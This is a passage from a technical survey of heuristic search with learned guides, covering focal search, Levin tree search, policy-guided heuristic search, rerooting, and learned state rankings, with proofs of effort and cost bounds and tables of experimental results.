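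Narayanan, Aine and Likhachev (2015), in *Improved Multi-Heuristic A\* for Searching with Uncalibrated Heuristics*, measured how serious this is using 19 guides for a similar robot. One guide favoured states with the arm tucked in, which helps in doorways but does not estimate distance. With a cost factor of 10, the original algorithm solved none of 100 tasks. Three revised versions, which use each guide only to rank states, solved between 74 and 83. They have the same kind of cost bound and still expand no state more than twice.

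A learned guide's values can also be too small to affect the search much. *FlexPath* (2026) uses a network that marks, with values between 0 and 1, which squares of a map are likely to lie on a good path. In Multi-Heuristic A*, path costs of dozens of steps largely determine the search order, and differences of less than 1 hardly change it, so *FlexPath* multiplies the network's output by a constant. In focal search, it uses the output directly because only the order of the values matters.

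### Experiments with learned guides

In *Bounded Suboptimal Search with Learned Heuristics for Multi-Agent Systems*, Spies, Todescato and colleagues (2019) used a neural network to guide focal search when planning for robots that escort a self-driving car through a car park. The car may advance only when the robots can together see every square around its front. They trained the network on optimal plans to predict the robots' moves, then ranked each state by the probability of the path leading to it. This probability shrinks with every move, which favours short paths, so they extended all paths to the same length by assuming random moves for the remainder.

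On 100 two-robot tasks with a five-minute limit each, A* solved 90%. Following the network's moves without search solved at most 60%, and using its cost estimates directly in A* solved about 80%. Focal search guided by the network solved all 100 and found its first solution within about a second on average. For that first solution, w was infinite, so the guide could choose any state. The proven factor C/f_min, computed afterwards, averaged 7.2, while the solutions actually cost 3.1 times the optimum. After five minutes of further search, the proven factor was 4.2 and the actual one 2.0.

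Araneda, Greco and Baier (2021), in *Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search*, asked how accurate a policy must be to be useful. A policy that picks an optimal move 95% of the time has only a 7.7% chance of picking 50 in a row. They tried several ways to guide the search with a policy, and the fastest was to count discrepancies, which are the moves on a path that differ from the policy's first choice.

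The discrepancy count, which is the number of moves that depart from the policy's first choice, comes from the probability that a path begins an optimal one. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time and there are four possible moves. Following its first choice multiplies the probability by 0.9, and each of the other three moves multiplies it by 0.1/3, or about 0.03. One discrepancy lowers the probability as much as about 32 moves that follow the policy, so counting only discrepancies ranks paths in nearly the same order as the probability does.

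In tests on small puzzles with artificial policies of known accuracy, focal search was worth using instead of weighted A* once the policy was at least 80% accurate. Araneda and colleagues then trained a network on 1.5 million examples from the 15-puzzle, reaching 87.5% accuracy. With w = 2, the best guides reduced expansions about tenfold compared with weighted A*. They reduced running time only about threefold, because evaluating the network made each expansion about ten times slower.

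K-focal search reduces evaluation time with the batching described in the first section, expanding the best K states in FOCAL at once. The bound is unchanged because every state in FOCAL is eligible for expansion. *K-Focal Search for Slow Learned Heuristics* (Greco, Toro and colleagues, 2022) applied it to Rubik's Cube, using a pattern database as the trusted heuristic and DeepCubeA's network to guide the search. With w = 2.5 and 30 minutes per cube, ordinary focal search solved 9 of 100 cubes and weighted A* solved none. K-focal search solved 11 with K = 1 and 89 with K = 480.

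That gain comes mostly from needing fewer expansions rather than from faster evaluation. With K = 480, the search needed only about a fifth as many expansions as with K = 1, even though the count for unsolved cubes stops at the time limit. Its speed rose only from about 121 to 142 expansions per second. Expanding many states at once makes the search try alternatives that the network ranks slightly lower, so a single bad estimate affects the search less.

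*Avoiding Errors in Learned Heuristics in Bounded-Suboptimal Search* (Greco and Baier, 2022) reports an even larger effect on the 24-tile sliding puzzle. The network's average error grew with the distance to the goal, so the search could spend a long time in regions that only looked promising. All the methods in the table have the same cost bound (w = 1.5), and all except weighted A* use the same network.

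| Method | Solved (%) | Expansions | Average cost | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted A*, no network | 68 | 2,362,299 | 112.2 | 1,016 |
| Focal search | 96 | 31,689 | 111.5 | 84 |
| Focal search, counting discrepancies | 100 | 340 | 110.3 | 1.4 |
| K-focal search, K = 5 | 100 | 523 | 103.6 | 0.8 |

Learned guides also work in more specialised planners. Huang, Dilkina and Koenig (2021), in *Learning Node-Selection Strategies in Bounded-Suboptimal Conflict-Based Search for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, trained a model to choose from the focal list of a planner that routes many agents without collisions. With this model, the planner solved more problems in less time on five types of map. *Learning Local Heuristics for Search-Based Navigation Planning* (2023) uses networks that learn local estimates instead of the full distance to the goal, and reports 2 to 20 times fewer expansions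 with a bounded cost.

### Spending some expansions on the lower bound

If a guide keeps choosing states that leave f_min unchanged, the threshold stays the same and a good state just above it remains ineligible. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (Vu, Le and colleagues, September 2026) proposes following the guide with probability p and otherwise expanding a state with the lowest f on OPEN. Expanding enough of those states raises f_min and makes more states eligible. The proof of the factor w still holds because a state with f = f_min is always in FOCAL. The revised versions by Narayanan and colleagues already did something similar by expanding one state from the anchor after every round of guides.

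Vu and colleagues tested seven values of w between 1.05 and 2, with p = 0.7 and hand-written guides. The share of successful runs rose from 44.3% to 83.6% on the 15-puzzle with three kinds of move cost, and from 58.3% to 96.4% on travelling-salesman problems with 50 cities. In one difficult 15-puzzle run, ordinary focal search needed 444,774 expansions and the new method needed 43,972.

The method helps when useful states lie just above the threshold and the guide can identify them once they become eligible. These conditions often did not hold in pancake sorting, where each move flips the top part of a stack. For one stack of 101 pancakes, f_min stayed at 98 throughout the search, so with w = 1.25 the threshold was 122.5. The solution had a cost of 117, so it was eligible from the start. Ordinary focal search found it in 147 expansions, while the new method made the same 147 plus 30 that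 did not help.

A loose bound has the same effect. On the 50-city problems with w = 1.05, the new method solved 77 of 100 and ordinary focal search solved 25. With w = 2, both solved every problem, but the new method made 26% more expansions on average and took nearly twice as long.

These tests did not include a neural heuristic. The gain may be larger or smaller with one, because it makes different errors from a hand-written heuristic and takes longer to evaluate.

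### How much time a bad guide can waste

Research on algorithms with predictions studies how an algorithm should use advice that may be wrong. It evaluates an algorithm by its consistency, which is how well it does compared with the best possible when the advice is good, and its robustness, which is how badly it can do when the advice is arbitrarily bad. Consistency in this sense is unrelated to the consistency of a heuristic, which compares the estimates of neighbouring states.

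Alternating between two searches gives a bound of both kinds. Run the guided search and a default search that ignores the guide, each with its own OPEN list, and give each one expansion in turn. Suppose they would need T_guided and T_default expansions on their own. When the faster one finishes, the other has made at most as many expansions, so

total expansions ≤ 2 · min(T_guided, T_default).

Running a search with the learned heuristic beside a default search with the trusted one takes at most twice the work of the default search alone, however bad the learned heuristic is. If both searches guarantee a solution within the same factor w of optimal, so does the combination, whichever finishes first. The combination has to store two sets of states.

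The two searches can get unequal shares of the expansions. If the guided search gets a fraction q, the total is at most about T_guided/q when the guide is good and T_default/(1 − q) when it is bad. With q = 0.9, the example split from the second section, the combined search makes at most about 11% more expansions than the guided search alone, and at most ten times as many as the default alone.

Expansion counts are misleading when one search takes longer per expansion than the other. Araneda and colleagues' network made each expansion about ten times slower, so strict alternation would give the default search only one eleventh of the time. If the network guides the search badly, the combination could take 11 times as long as the default search alone. Alternating equal periods of time instead of expansions brings the worst case back to twice as long.

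Probabilistic focal search gives a similar guarantee with a single OPEN list if h is consistent. A state with the lowest f on OPEN then always has its lowest possible g, because otherwise some state on a lower-cost path to it would be on OPEN with a lower f. So the expansions that ignore the guide never repeat a state, and they expand only states with f ≤ C*. If there are N such states, the search ends after at most N of these expansions. They make up a fraction 1 − p of the total on average, so the expected number of expansions is at most N/(1 − p), or about 3.3·N with p = 0.7, whereas ordinary focal search has no such limit.

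These guarantees are of little use when the default search is slow. On the Rubik's Cube test, weighted A* solved no cubes in 30 minutes, so a guarantee of taking at most twice as long would have had little practical value. N is also the number of states plain A* may have to expand, which is far too many on large problems.

### When proving the bound takes most of the time

A good guide can help focal search find a solution quickly, but the search must also prove that the solution's cost is within a factor of w of the optimal cost C*. Vu and colleagues show that focal search cannot return a goal while f_min is below C*/w, because the goal's cost would have to be less than C*. If the trusted heuristic h is consistent, f_min reaches a value L only after the search has expanded every state whose f, computed with the lowest possible g, is below L. This set of states depends on h and L, so even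 a perfect guide cannot avoid expanding them.

On Rubik's Cube, this work grows quickly as w approaches 1. A typical cube is 18 moves from solved, and Korf's tables give an average estimate of 8.9. With w = 2, f_min has to reach only 9, which is close to the tables' initial estimate. With w = 1.1, it has to reach 17, so the search must expand every state with f up to 16, while a search for an optimal solution must go up to 17. Each further move multiplies the number of states by about 13, so accepting solutions up to 10% too long saves roughly that factor. Korf's program generated about 350 billion nodes per cube, so a search with w = 1.1 would still generate billions even if the learned heuristic were perfect.

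In the car-park experiment, the lower bound f_min was only about 43% of the optimal cost, since the proven factor was 7.2 and the actual factor was 3.1. The trusted heuristic counted the car's remaining steps but ignored the robots' moves, each of which also added 1 to the solution cost. With that lower bound, even an optimal solution would have had a proven factor of about 2.3. Five more minutes of search greatly reduced the cost of the solutions but raised the lower bound only to about 48% of the optimum.

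When the trusted heuristic is weak, a learned policy therefore helps at loose bounds but not at tight ones. Araneda and colleagues found that learned policies helped most when the trusted heuristic was poor, because weighted A* then had little to guide it. As w approached 1, the advantage disappeared. The policy-guided search and weighted A* had to expand about the same number of states to prove the bound, and weighted A* was faster because it maintains only one queue. With a tight bound, a stronger admissible heuristic saves more time than a better learned policy.

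## Bounds on search effort from a learned policy

Focal search limits the cost of its solution however bad its guide is, but a bad guide can make the search very long. Levin tree search, the policy-guided algorithm from the second section, limits the number of expansions instead of the solution's cost. This limit depends only on a solution's length and the probability the policy gives it, so a well-trained policy keeps the limit low.

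### The bound and its proof

Levin tree search orders nodes by d₀(n)/π(n), where d₀(n) is the depth plus one, or the number of nodes on the path from the root to n, counting both ends. Orseau and colleagues proved that for every goal node n*,

expansions ≤ d₀(n*)/π(n*).

If there are several goals, the lowest of these values applies. Call it c. The proof has four steps.

1. Each step down a path adds one to d₀ and cannot raise π, so d₀/π rises along every path. The search therefore reaches a goal with value c before it expands any node with a value above c.
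2. The expanded nodes form a tree. Each of them lies on the path from the root to some leaf ℓ of this tree, and that path contains d₀(ℓ) nodes. The number of expansions is therefore at most the sum of d₀(ℓ) over all the leaves.
3. Every leaf has a value of at most c, so d₀(ℓ) ≤ c·π(ℓ).
4. A policy divides each node's probability among its children. No leaf lies below another, so the leaves' probabilities add up to at most 1.

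Together these give

expansions ≤ Σ d₀(ℓ) ≤ c·Σ π(ℓ) ≤ c.

The proof requires only that the policy's probabilities be nonnegative and sum to at most 1 at each node. It therefore holds however the policy is trained, but bad training can make c enormous.

The order of expansion ignores step costs, so the solution can be much longer than necessary. Suppose the policy assigns probability 0.01 to a 2-move solution and probability 0.95 to each move of a 20-move solution. Their values are 3/0.01 = 300 and 21/0.95²⁰ ≈ 59, so the search returns the longer solution because its value is lower.

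The table gives the bound for a solution of 20 actions under different policies.

| Probability of the correct actions | π(n*) | Bound d₀/π | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 each | 0.36 | 59 | 37 |
| 0.8 each | 0.012 | 1,800 | 430 |
| 0.5 each | 0.00000095 | 22 million | 2.1 million |
| 0.95 for nineteen, 0.001 for one | 0.00038 | 56,000 | 2,700 to 34,000 |
| 0.95 for nineteen, 0 for one | 0 | none | none |

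The last column comes from *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024). Step 2 of the proof counts a node once for every leaf below it. The paper avoids this double counting by ordering nodes by the sum of 1/π over the nodes on the path to each node, which is never more than d₀/π. With two actions per state and probability 0.5 for each, the sum for a node at depth 20 is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,151, exactly the number of nodes down to that depth. The sum also depends on where a mistake occurs. One action with probability 0.001 gives a bound of about 34,000 if it comes first and about 2,700 if it comes last, because an early mistake increases every later term.

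### When the bound is informative

Computing the bound for a new problem requires the length and probability of a solution, which are unknown until the search finds one. By then, the actual number of expansions is also known. Focal search is more helpful here because f_min gives a lower bound on the optimal cost while the search is still running.

If the lowest value on OPEN in an unfinished Levin tree search is c, every solution not yet found has d₀/π of at least c. For example, when c reaches one million, the policy gives any remaining 20-action solution a probability of at most 0.000021. Either the policy is bad for this problem or the problem has no solution of that length, but the search does not show which.

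With a poor policy, the bound can exceed the effort of an unguided search. In the second section's 30-move example, a uniform policy gives a bound of 31 × 4³⁰, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁹, which is more than 20 times the figure for breadth-first search.

Levin tree search may expand far fewer nodes than the bound allows if many paths lead to the same states. When the policy depends only on the current state, the search can discard a path to a state it has already expanded through a path that was at least as probable. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a binary tree in which every left child is the same state as the root. Discarding these repeats leaves about 2d nodes down to depth d, while the bound for a uniform policy grows as 2^d.

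### Keeping probabilities above zero

A single zero on the solution path removes the guarantee. The usual remedy is to mix the learned policy with a uniform one at every step:

new probability = (1 − ε) · learned probability + ε / number of actions.

With four actions and ε = 0.01, every action has a probability of at least 0.0025. In the last row of the table, the probability of the correct action that had been 0 rises to 0.0025, and that of each other correct action falls from 0.95 to 0.943, so the bound becomes about 26,000. Without the policy's mistake, mixing would have raised the bound only from 59 to 68.

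Mixing at every step, as in HIPS-ε, works well if the policy makes occasional mistakes but badly if it is wrong everywhere, because each mistake multiplies the bound. If the policy gave zero probability to all 20 correct actions, the bound would be about 2 × 10⁵³.

The alternative is to average the probabilities of whole paths. With weight α on the learned policy, the bound is at most 1/α times the learned policy's bound and at most 1/(1 − α) times the uniform policy's. With α = 0.9, even a useless learned policy gives a bound at most ten times the uniform one, as with the unequal split between two searches in the previous section. However, if the learned policy assigns zero probability to one step of a path, it assigns zero to the whole path, so its predictions at the other steps don't lower the bound. The bound in the example is therefore ten times the uniform bound, or about 2 × 10¹⁴,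 compared with 26,000 for mixing at every step.

Orseau and colleagues tested a learned policy on 1,000 computer-generated Sokoban levels and found that mixing in 1% of a uniform policy reduced total expansions from 6.6 million to 5.0 million. The unmixed search solved every level but spent well over half its expansions on two of them. On the other 998, it used about 2.7 million expansions. LAMA, a strong conventional planner, used 3.1 million on those 998 levels and solved all 1,000 with 3.2 million. The learned policy had trained only on the roughly 65% of levels it could solve by following its own sampled moves, which probably explains the few levels that took so many expansions.

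### Sampling when there are many solutions

The Levin bound uses the probability of a single solution. If a problem has many solutions, each may be improbable even though the policy is very likely to reach one of them.

LubyTS, which Orseau and colleagues introduced together with Levin tree search, samples paths from the policy instead. It limits successive samples to lengths of 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on, so the limit keeps growing but most samples are short. If π_d⁺ is the total probability of all the goals whose paths contain at most d nodes, the expected number of expansions is at most

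d + (d/π_d⁺) · (log₂(d/π_d⁺) + 6.1), for every d.

In a binary tree with a uniform policy, suppose the only goals are half of the nodes at depth 20. LubyTS needs about 500 expansions on average, while Levin tree search needs at least a million because it expands all the shallower nodes first.

When only one path leads to the goal, sampling wastes effort by repeating the same paths. Sokoban seems closer to this case. The best version of LubyTS solved about 896 of the 1,000 levels, but it needs far less memory because it stores only one path at a time.

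### No search can do much better on an unknown tree

Given any search algorithm and any policy whose probabilities add up to 1 at each node, Orseau and Lelis construct a tree on which the algorithm needs nearly as many expansions as the Levin bound. The root splits into several infinite chains, each with some probability under the policy. They run the algorithm for a while and count the nodes it expands in each chain. Then they divide each count by the chain's probability, choose the chain with the lowest result, and put the only goal two steps beyond the last node expanded there.

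Suppose the chains have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the algorithm has expanded 90 nodes in the first and 30 in the second. Dividing expansions by probability gives 90/0.9 = 100 and 30/0.1 = 300, so the goal goes in the more probable chain. The algorithm has made 120 expansions, more than the lower bound of 100, and still has not found the goal.

This argument counts the nodes that an algorithm must examine, so it does not rest on any conjecture about computational complexity. But it applies only when expanding nodes one after another is the algorithm's only way to learn about the tree. It does not cover, for example, a program that exploits the rules of Rubik's Cube. The result also concerns the worst tree for each algorithm, so another algorithm may do much better than Levin tree search on a particular puzzle.

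### Adding a heuristic

Levin tree search takes no account of how far a node is from the goal. Policy-guided heuristic search (PHS), by Orseau and Lelis, adds a heuristic factor η(n) ≥ 1 and expands nodes in increasing order of

φ(n) = η(n) · d₀(n)/π(n).

The general version replaces d₀ with any measure of effort used along the path, such as computing time. The factor η estimates how much d₀/π will grow between n and the best solution below it. If η = 1 everywhere, PHS is the same as Levin tree search.

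Unlike d₀/π, φ can fall along a path. The search must still get past the highest value on the path before it can reach the solution. Let η⁺(n) be the factor that would give n the highest φ found anywhere on its path. Then

expansions ≤ (d₀(n*)/π(n*)) · η⁺(n*) · Σ π(ℓ)/η⁺(ℓ),

where ℓ runs over the leaves of the search tree when PHS reaches n*. The proof follows the same steps as before and assumes that no two nodes share a state. High factors at the leaves lower the bound because they keep the search out of those regions. A high factor on the solution path raises it.

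For example, suppose a policy assigns probability 0.8 to each action in a 20-action solution. The Levin bound is then about 1,800. Halfway along the path, d₀/π is about 100, so the correct η there is about 18. If the heuristic instead sets η to 180 there and 1 everywhere else, the search may have to expand every node with a value up to about 18,000 before it continues along this path. The bound is then ten times higher than without a heuristic.

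PHS has its own notion of admissibility, which rules this out. A factor η is PHS-admissible if it equals 1 at every solution and φ(n) never exceeds φ at any solution below n. Then η⁺(n*) = 1, and the bound is never higher than the Levin bound. If η⁺ is at least 4 at every leaf, the bound is at most a quarter of the Levin bound. An ordinary admissible heuristic h for the number of remaining moves gives a PHS-admissible factor, η = (d₀ + h)/d₀. This makes φ(n) = (d₀(n) + h(n))/π(n), which cannot exceed d₀/π at a solution below n because the solution is at least h(n) moves further on and no more probable. PHS-admissibility does not guarantee that the solution found is optimal.

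This factor is usually too low, since it accounts for the extra moves but not for the loss of probability they bring. A more aggressive version, PHS*, assumes the remaining moves will be about as probable on average as those already made. After 10 moves with probability 0.8 each and an estimated 10 to go, it uses a final probability of roughly 0.8²⁰. The resulting factor can be too high, so only the general bound applies.

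Orseau and Lelis tested both versions with learned policies and heuristics on 1,000 problems of each type. The Witness is a puzzle in which the player draws a line to separate coloured squares. The table gives average expansions for two types, and the number solved and average solution length for the 24-tile sliding puzzle.

| Method | Sokoban | The Witness | 24 tiles: solved | 24 tiles: moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
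| Levin tree search | 2,640 | 520 | 9 | 145 |
| PHS with η = (d₀ + h)/d₀ | 2,130 | 408 | 4 | 120 |
| PHS* | 1,522 | 782 | 1,000 | 224 |
| Weighted A*, w = 1.5 | 3,729 | 18,345 | 1,000 | 130 |

The aggressive version solved every tile puzzle problem, although it has the weaker guarantee. Its solutions were 72% longer than those of weighted A*, which also needed fewer expansions. PUCT, another method that combines a policy with estimated values, solved none.

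### Training directly on the bound

The Levin bound can also serve as a training loss. After solving a set of problems, a program can sum d/π over the solutions, where d is the depth, and adjust the policy to reduce the total. Apart from a constant, this total bounds from above the number of expansions needed to find the same solutions again.

Training a neural network on such a loss is not guaranteed to reach the minimum. In *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023) replaced the network with a simpler policy for which the loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. Their policy consists of many small tables, each based on one part of the state. For Rubik's Cube, each table uses only two of the 20 movable pieces, and one additional table uses the previous move. Each table stores a probability for every possible action under each pattern it covers.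 The policy multiplies each action's probabilities across the tables and rescales the products to sum to 1.

Multiplying several tables together can produce a confident decision even when each table contains little information. Suppose three tables each give 0.01 to a different one of the moves down, left and right, and 0.33 to each of the other three moves. In each table, moving up is only as likely as two other moves. In the normalized product, moving up has a probability of about 92%, because it is the only move that doesn't have a probability of 0.01 in any table.

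If each table stores the logarithm β of an unscaled probability, the loss for a solution with actions a₁, …, a_d is

d · ∏ⱼ Σₐ exp(Σ_c (β_{c,a} − β_{c,aⱼ})),

where j runs over the steps of the solution, a over the actions available at that step, and c over the patterns present in the state. Multiplying out the product gives a sum of exponentials of linear functions of β. Each of these is convex, and so is their sum.

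Convexity guarantees the best parameters only for a given set of solutions. Another policy might find different solutions to the same problems with a much lower bound, and Orseau and colleagues leave this as an open question. Their experiments alternate between searching and training on whatever the search has solved, which differs slightly from the setting of their convergence theorem.

The simpler policy nevertheless did better than the neural networks on all three earlier puzzle types. It solved every 24-tile puzzle, while the network version of Levin tree search had solved fewer than 1%, and it reduced average expansions on The Witness from 520 to 103. On 1,000 scrambled Rubik's Cubes, it needed 498 expansions on average, compared with roughly 600,000 for DeepCubeA. The bound would be as low as 498 for a solution of average length only if the policy gave the correct moves an average probability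 of about 98%.

The solutions averaged 81.7 quarter turns, however, while DeepCubeA's averaged 21.5. DeepCubeA aims for short solutions, so the two systems solve different problems.

### Restarting the search at promising nodes

Even with a good policy, finding a long solution takes a lot of search because the action probabilities along the path are multiplied together. Rerooting limits this effort by treating some nodes along the way as new starting points. The algorithm √LTS (pronounced "root-LTS"), from a 2024 paper by Orseau and colleagues, behaves as if a separate Levin tree search started at every node it expands, and it divides the effort among these searches according to weights.

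A rerooter is the function that assigns the weights. It may use any information available when the search expands a node, for instance that the player has just found a key. Write r(m) for the weight of node m, and π(n′|m) for the probability of reaching n′ from m. √LTS expands nodes in increasing order of

the minimum, over ancestors m of n, of (1/r(m)) · Σ 1/π(n′|m),

where the sum covers the nodes after m on the path to n. A node is therefore cheap if some ancestor has a high weight and the policy considers the path from that ancestor probable, even if the path from the root is very improbable.

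To state the guarantee, choose any nodes n₁, n₂, …, n_m along the solution path, starting with the root and ending with the solution. Let Cᵢ be the sum of 1/π(n′|nᵢ) from nᵢ to the next chosen node, including both ends. This is the tighter Levin bound for that part of the path. Let rᵢ be the weight of nᵢ, and Rⱼ the total weight of all the nodes that the search expands from nⱼ until just before it reaches nⱼ₊₁. Then

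expansions ≤ Σⱼ Rⱼ · max{Cᵢ/rᵢ : i ≥ j},

with i and j running from 1 to m − 1. If R is the sum of all the Rⱼ, a simpler but looser form is

expansions ≤ R · maxᵢ (Cᵢ/rᵢ).

These hold for every choice of nodes, so the best division into subtasks counts even if nobody knows what it is.

Suppose the goal is at depth 30 of a binary tree and the policy is uniform. Levin tree search may need 2³¹ − 1 expansions, about 2.1 billion. If the rerooter gives weight 1 to the root and to the nodes at depths 10 and 20 on the solution path, and 0 to all others, then each part of the path has C = 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047. The total weight is 3, so √LTS needs at most 6,141 expansions. The reduction is exponential because √LTS adds the expansions for the three subtasks, whereas a single search from the root multiplies them.

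Misleading nodes reduce the benefit in proportion to their weight. Adding 1,000 misleading nodes of weight 1 raises the bound to about 2.1 million, still a thousandth of the original. Orseau and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of loss in general. When *q* marked nodes each lie at most *a* levels below another, and the goal may be within *a* levels of any of them, every algorithm needs at least (*q* + 1)·2^(*a*−1) expansions on average. √LTS needs at most about four times as many.

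If the rerooter keeps finding new misleading nodes, the search may never reach the goal. Dividing each new weight by the total weight so far, including its own, prevents this. The search effort of √LTS is then at most 1 + ln(R/r₁) times the tighter Levin bound, where R is the total of the original weights and r₁ is the first of them. With a million marked nodes of equal weight, this factor is about 15. A bad rerooter can therefore waste only limited effort, provided the policy is good enough for the Levin bound to be useful.

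The same paper proves that a search sometimes cannot be this fast and also guarantee a bound on solution cost. Suppose five marked nodes, starting with the root, lie 10 levels apart and lead to a solution at depth 50. Another solution is hidden at random at depth 39, away from the marked path. √LTS finds the depth-50 solution within 10,240 expansions. A search that guarantees a solution within 1.25 times the shortest length must return the depth-39 solution, because 50 is more than 1.25 × 39. Finding that solution in a binary tree takes about 5 × 10¹¹ expansions on average.

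### Learning where to restart

The 2024 paper left open how to obtain a rerooter. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, May 2026) tested three rerooters.

The first divides the states found so far into clusters with many connections inside them and few between them, such as the rooms of a building. It gives each node a weight of 1 divided by the approximate size of its cluster, so the first states in a new room get high weights. To save time, it recomputes the clusters only after each 20% increase in the number of expansions.

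The heuristic rerooter uses a learned estimate h of the remaining distance and sets the weight of node n to exp(−10·h(n)/h(root)). A node with the same estimate as the root gets a weight of about 0.00005, one with half that estimate gets about 0.007, and one with an estimate near zero gets nearly 1. A hybrid rerooter adds the cluster and heuristic weights. If the two total weights are within a factor C of each other, the hybrid's bound is at most C + 1 times the bound from using, for each subtask, whichever rerooter gives it the larger share. Adding weights can also give a much lower bound than either rerooter has alone. In one example, two rerooters that each mark a different node on the solution path have bounds of about 4.2 million expansions each, while their sum has a bound of about 8,200.

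Tuero and colleagues trained every method from randomly initialized networks, allowing up to about 11.5 days of computing time. The table gives average expansions on separate test problems. The subgoal method is the strongest version of the approach they introduced in 2025.

| Method | BoulderDash | CraftWorld | Sokoban | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin tree search | 195,451 (10% solved) | 306,224 | 1,914 | 217 |
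| Weighted A*, w = 1.5 | 481 | 1,888 | 1,201 | 180,381 |
| Subgoals with PHS* | 360 | 1,413 | 1,631 | 46 |
| √LTS, clusters | 131 | 8,803 | 2,579 | 84 |
| √LTS, heuristic | 92 | 2,515 | 2,627 | 55 |
| √LTS, hybrid | 93 | 1,348 | 1,736 | 56 |

Weighted A* needed the fewest expansions on Sokoban, and the subgoal method needed the fewest on the travelling-salesman puzzles, so rerooting was not the best method everywhere. The largest numbers mostly come from methods that had not finished training when time ran out.

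The hybrid's advantage was more consistent in training. It needed 28 million expansions on BoulderDash, compared with 94 million for the subgoal method, and between 25% and 41% fewer on the other three. It was also less affected by irrelevant detail. When Tuero and colleagues filled 30% of the BoulderDash map with dirt that the player can walk through, the subgoal method solved only 11 of 10,000 training problems, while the hybrid completed its training even with 50% dirt.

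These rerooters do not divide by the total weight so far, so they lack the logarithmic guarantee. In the heuristic version, a million nodes that look as far from the goal as the root add only about 45 to the total weight, but a million nodes in a dead end that looks almost solved can add nearly a million, and the worst-case bound grows with them. This is consistent with the training results on the travelling-salesman puzzles, where a wrong move can make the problem unsolvable. The heuristic rerooter needed 694 million expansions on these puzzles, while the hybrid needed 13 million.

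### Levin tree search over a language model's thoughts

A language model assigns a probability to everything it writes, so it can serve as the policy without further training. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, applied Levin tree search to the trees of reasoning steps from the second section. The model samples three possible next thoughts at each expansion, and the program removes duplicates. A thought's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or parts of words that the model generates one at a time. Levin tree search also avoids the extra calls that Tree of Thoughts makes to rate partial solutions.

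Pendurkar and Sharon prove that the search reaches a finished answer within depth/π expansions, where the bound uses the lowest depth/π among the finished answers in the sampled tree. The search generates at most three times that many thoughts. The bound does not cover answers that the model did not sample, and a finished answer need not be correct.

The bound can also easily be vacuous, exceeding the number of nodes in the tree. Suppose an answer consists of five thoughts of 20 tokens each, and the model gives every token a probability of 0.9. Then π = 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and the bound is about 188,000 expansions. A tree with three thoughts per node and five levels has only 364 nodes. The bound is so much larger because the three sampled thoughts carry only a small part of the total probability. Rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 would lower the bound, but Pendurkar and Sharon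 decided against this because three equally unlikely thoughts would then look as good as three likely ones.

Levin tree search's order of expansion can be useful even when its bound is not. Depth-first search often finishes one line of reasoning before trying another, while Levin tree search switches to another line once the current one becomes improbable. Pendurkar and Sharon compared the two using four small language models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on Blocksworld, logic questions and sorting five numbers. The budget was large enough for depth-first search to finish an answer to every problem. Levin tree search was at least as accurate in all 28 combinations of model and task.

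The largest gain was on the logic questions, where Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 49.0% to 70.4%. The same model solved 6.5% of 12-step Blocksworld problems with Levin tree search and none with depth-first search. On four-step problems with a tighter budget, depth-first search sometimes did slightly better because it reaches a finished answer sooner.

If an independent checker rejected wrong answers, the bound would depend on the most favourable correct answer in the sampled tree. If the model had not sampled a correct answer, there would be no bound.

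## Learned state rankings and greedy search

A learned state ranking is enough to run greedy best-first search, which uses h only to choose the next state from OPEN. It does not provide the probabilities that limit the effort of Levin tree search or the lower bound that limits the cost of a focal search solution.

Hao, Trevizan and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding GBFS through Learned Pairwise Rankings*, state as a lemma that two heuristics produce the same greedy search if they put the states in the same order and ties are broken by the same rule. On the four-state graph from the first section, the values 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and G have the same effect as 900, 7 and −40. Both sets put B ahead of A, but the second doesn't estimate the cost of either path. In A*, the two sets could lead to different searches.

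### Perfect rankings

A perfect ranking would take the search straight to the goal. Chrestien and colleagues define it for any search with priority f = αg + βh, which covers A* (α = β = 1) and greedy search (α = 0, β = 1). If the search has expanded only the states before sᵢ on an optimal path s₀, s₁, …, s_l, then OPEN contains sᵢ and the other states generated but not yet expanded. The ranking is perfect if, at every step i from 1 to l, sᵢ has a strictly lower f than every other state on OPEN.

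Their theorem is that a search expands only states on one optimal path if and only if the ranking is perfect. More precisely, the search follows a given optimal path however it breaks ties if and only if the ranking is perfect for that path. With an imperfect ranking, a search can still stay on the path if it happens to break ties the right way.

The search begins with s₀ as the only state on OPEN. If the ranking is perfect, then whenever the search has expanded only the states before sᵢ on the path, sᵢ has the lowest f on OPEN, so the search selects it next. By induction, it reaches the goal s_l after l expansions. If instead another state on OPEN has an f equal to or below that of sᵢ at some step, the search may select that state and leave the path.

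The true remaining costs do not always give greedy search a perfect ranking. On the four-state graph, they are 3 for both A and B, so the two states tie and greedy search may return the path of cost 5 instead of the one of cost 4. A perfect ranking puts B behind both A and G, for example with values of 7 for A, 9 for B and 1 for G.

The loss can be much larger. If the step from S to B cost 1,000 and the step from B to G cost 2, the true remaining costs would be 3 at A and 2 at B. Greedy search would choose B and return a path of cost 1,002. When every step costs the same, greedy search with the true remaining costs returns an optimal path.

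A* with the true remaining costs always returns an optimal path, but ties can make it expand more states than necessary. Chrestien and colleagues describe a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent can travel between opposite corners by any of 70 shortest paths, each eight moves long. Every state has f = 8, so A* may expand nearly all 25 states. With a perfect ranking, which places the states on one path ahead of the others, the search needs eight expansions.

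For greedy search, one ranking may not suit every start state. In another of their graphs, the direct path from X to the goal has length 9, but the path through Y has length 2, so a search from X needs Y ranked ahead of the goal. Z is 1 from the goal and 9 from Y, so a search from Z needs the opposite order. A* can handle both start states because g differs between them.

### Two ways to train

Most learned heuristics come from regression, which minimises

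Σ (h(s) − h\*(s))², where s runs over the states on known solution paths.

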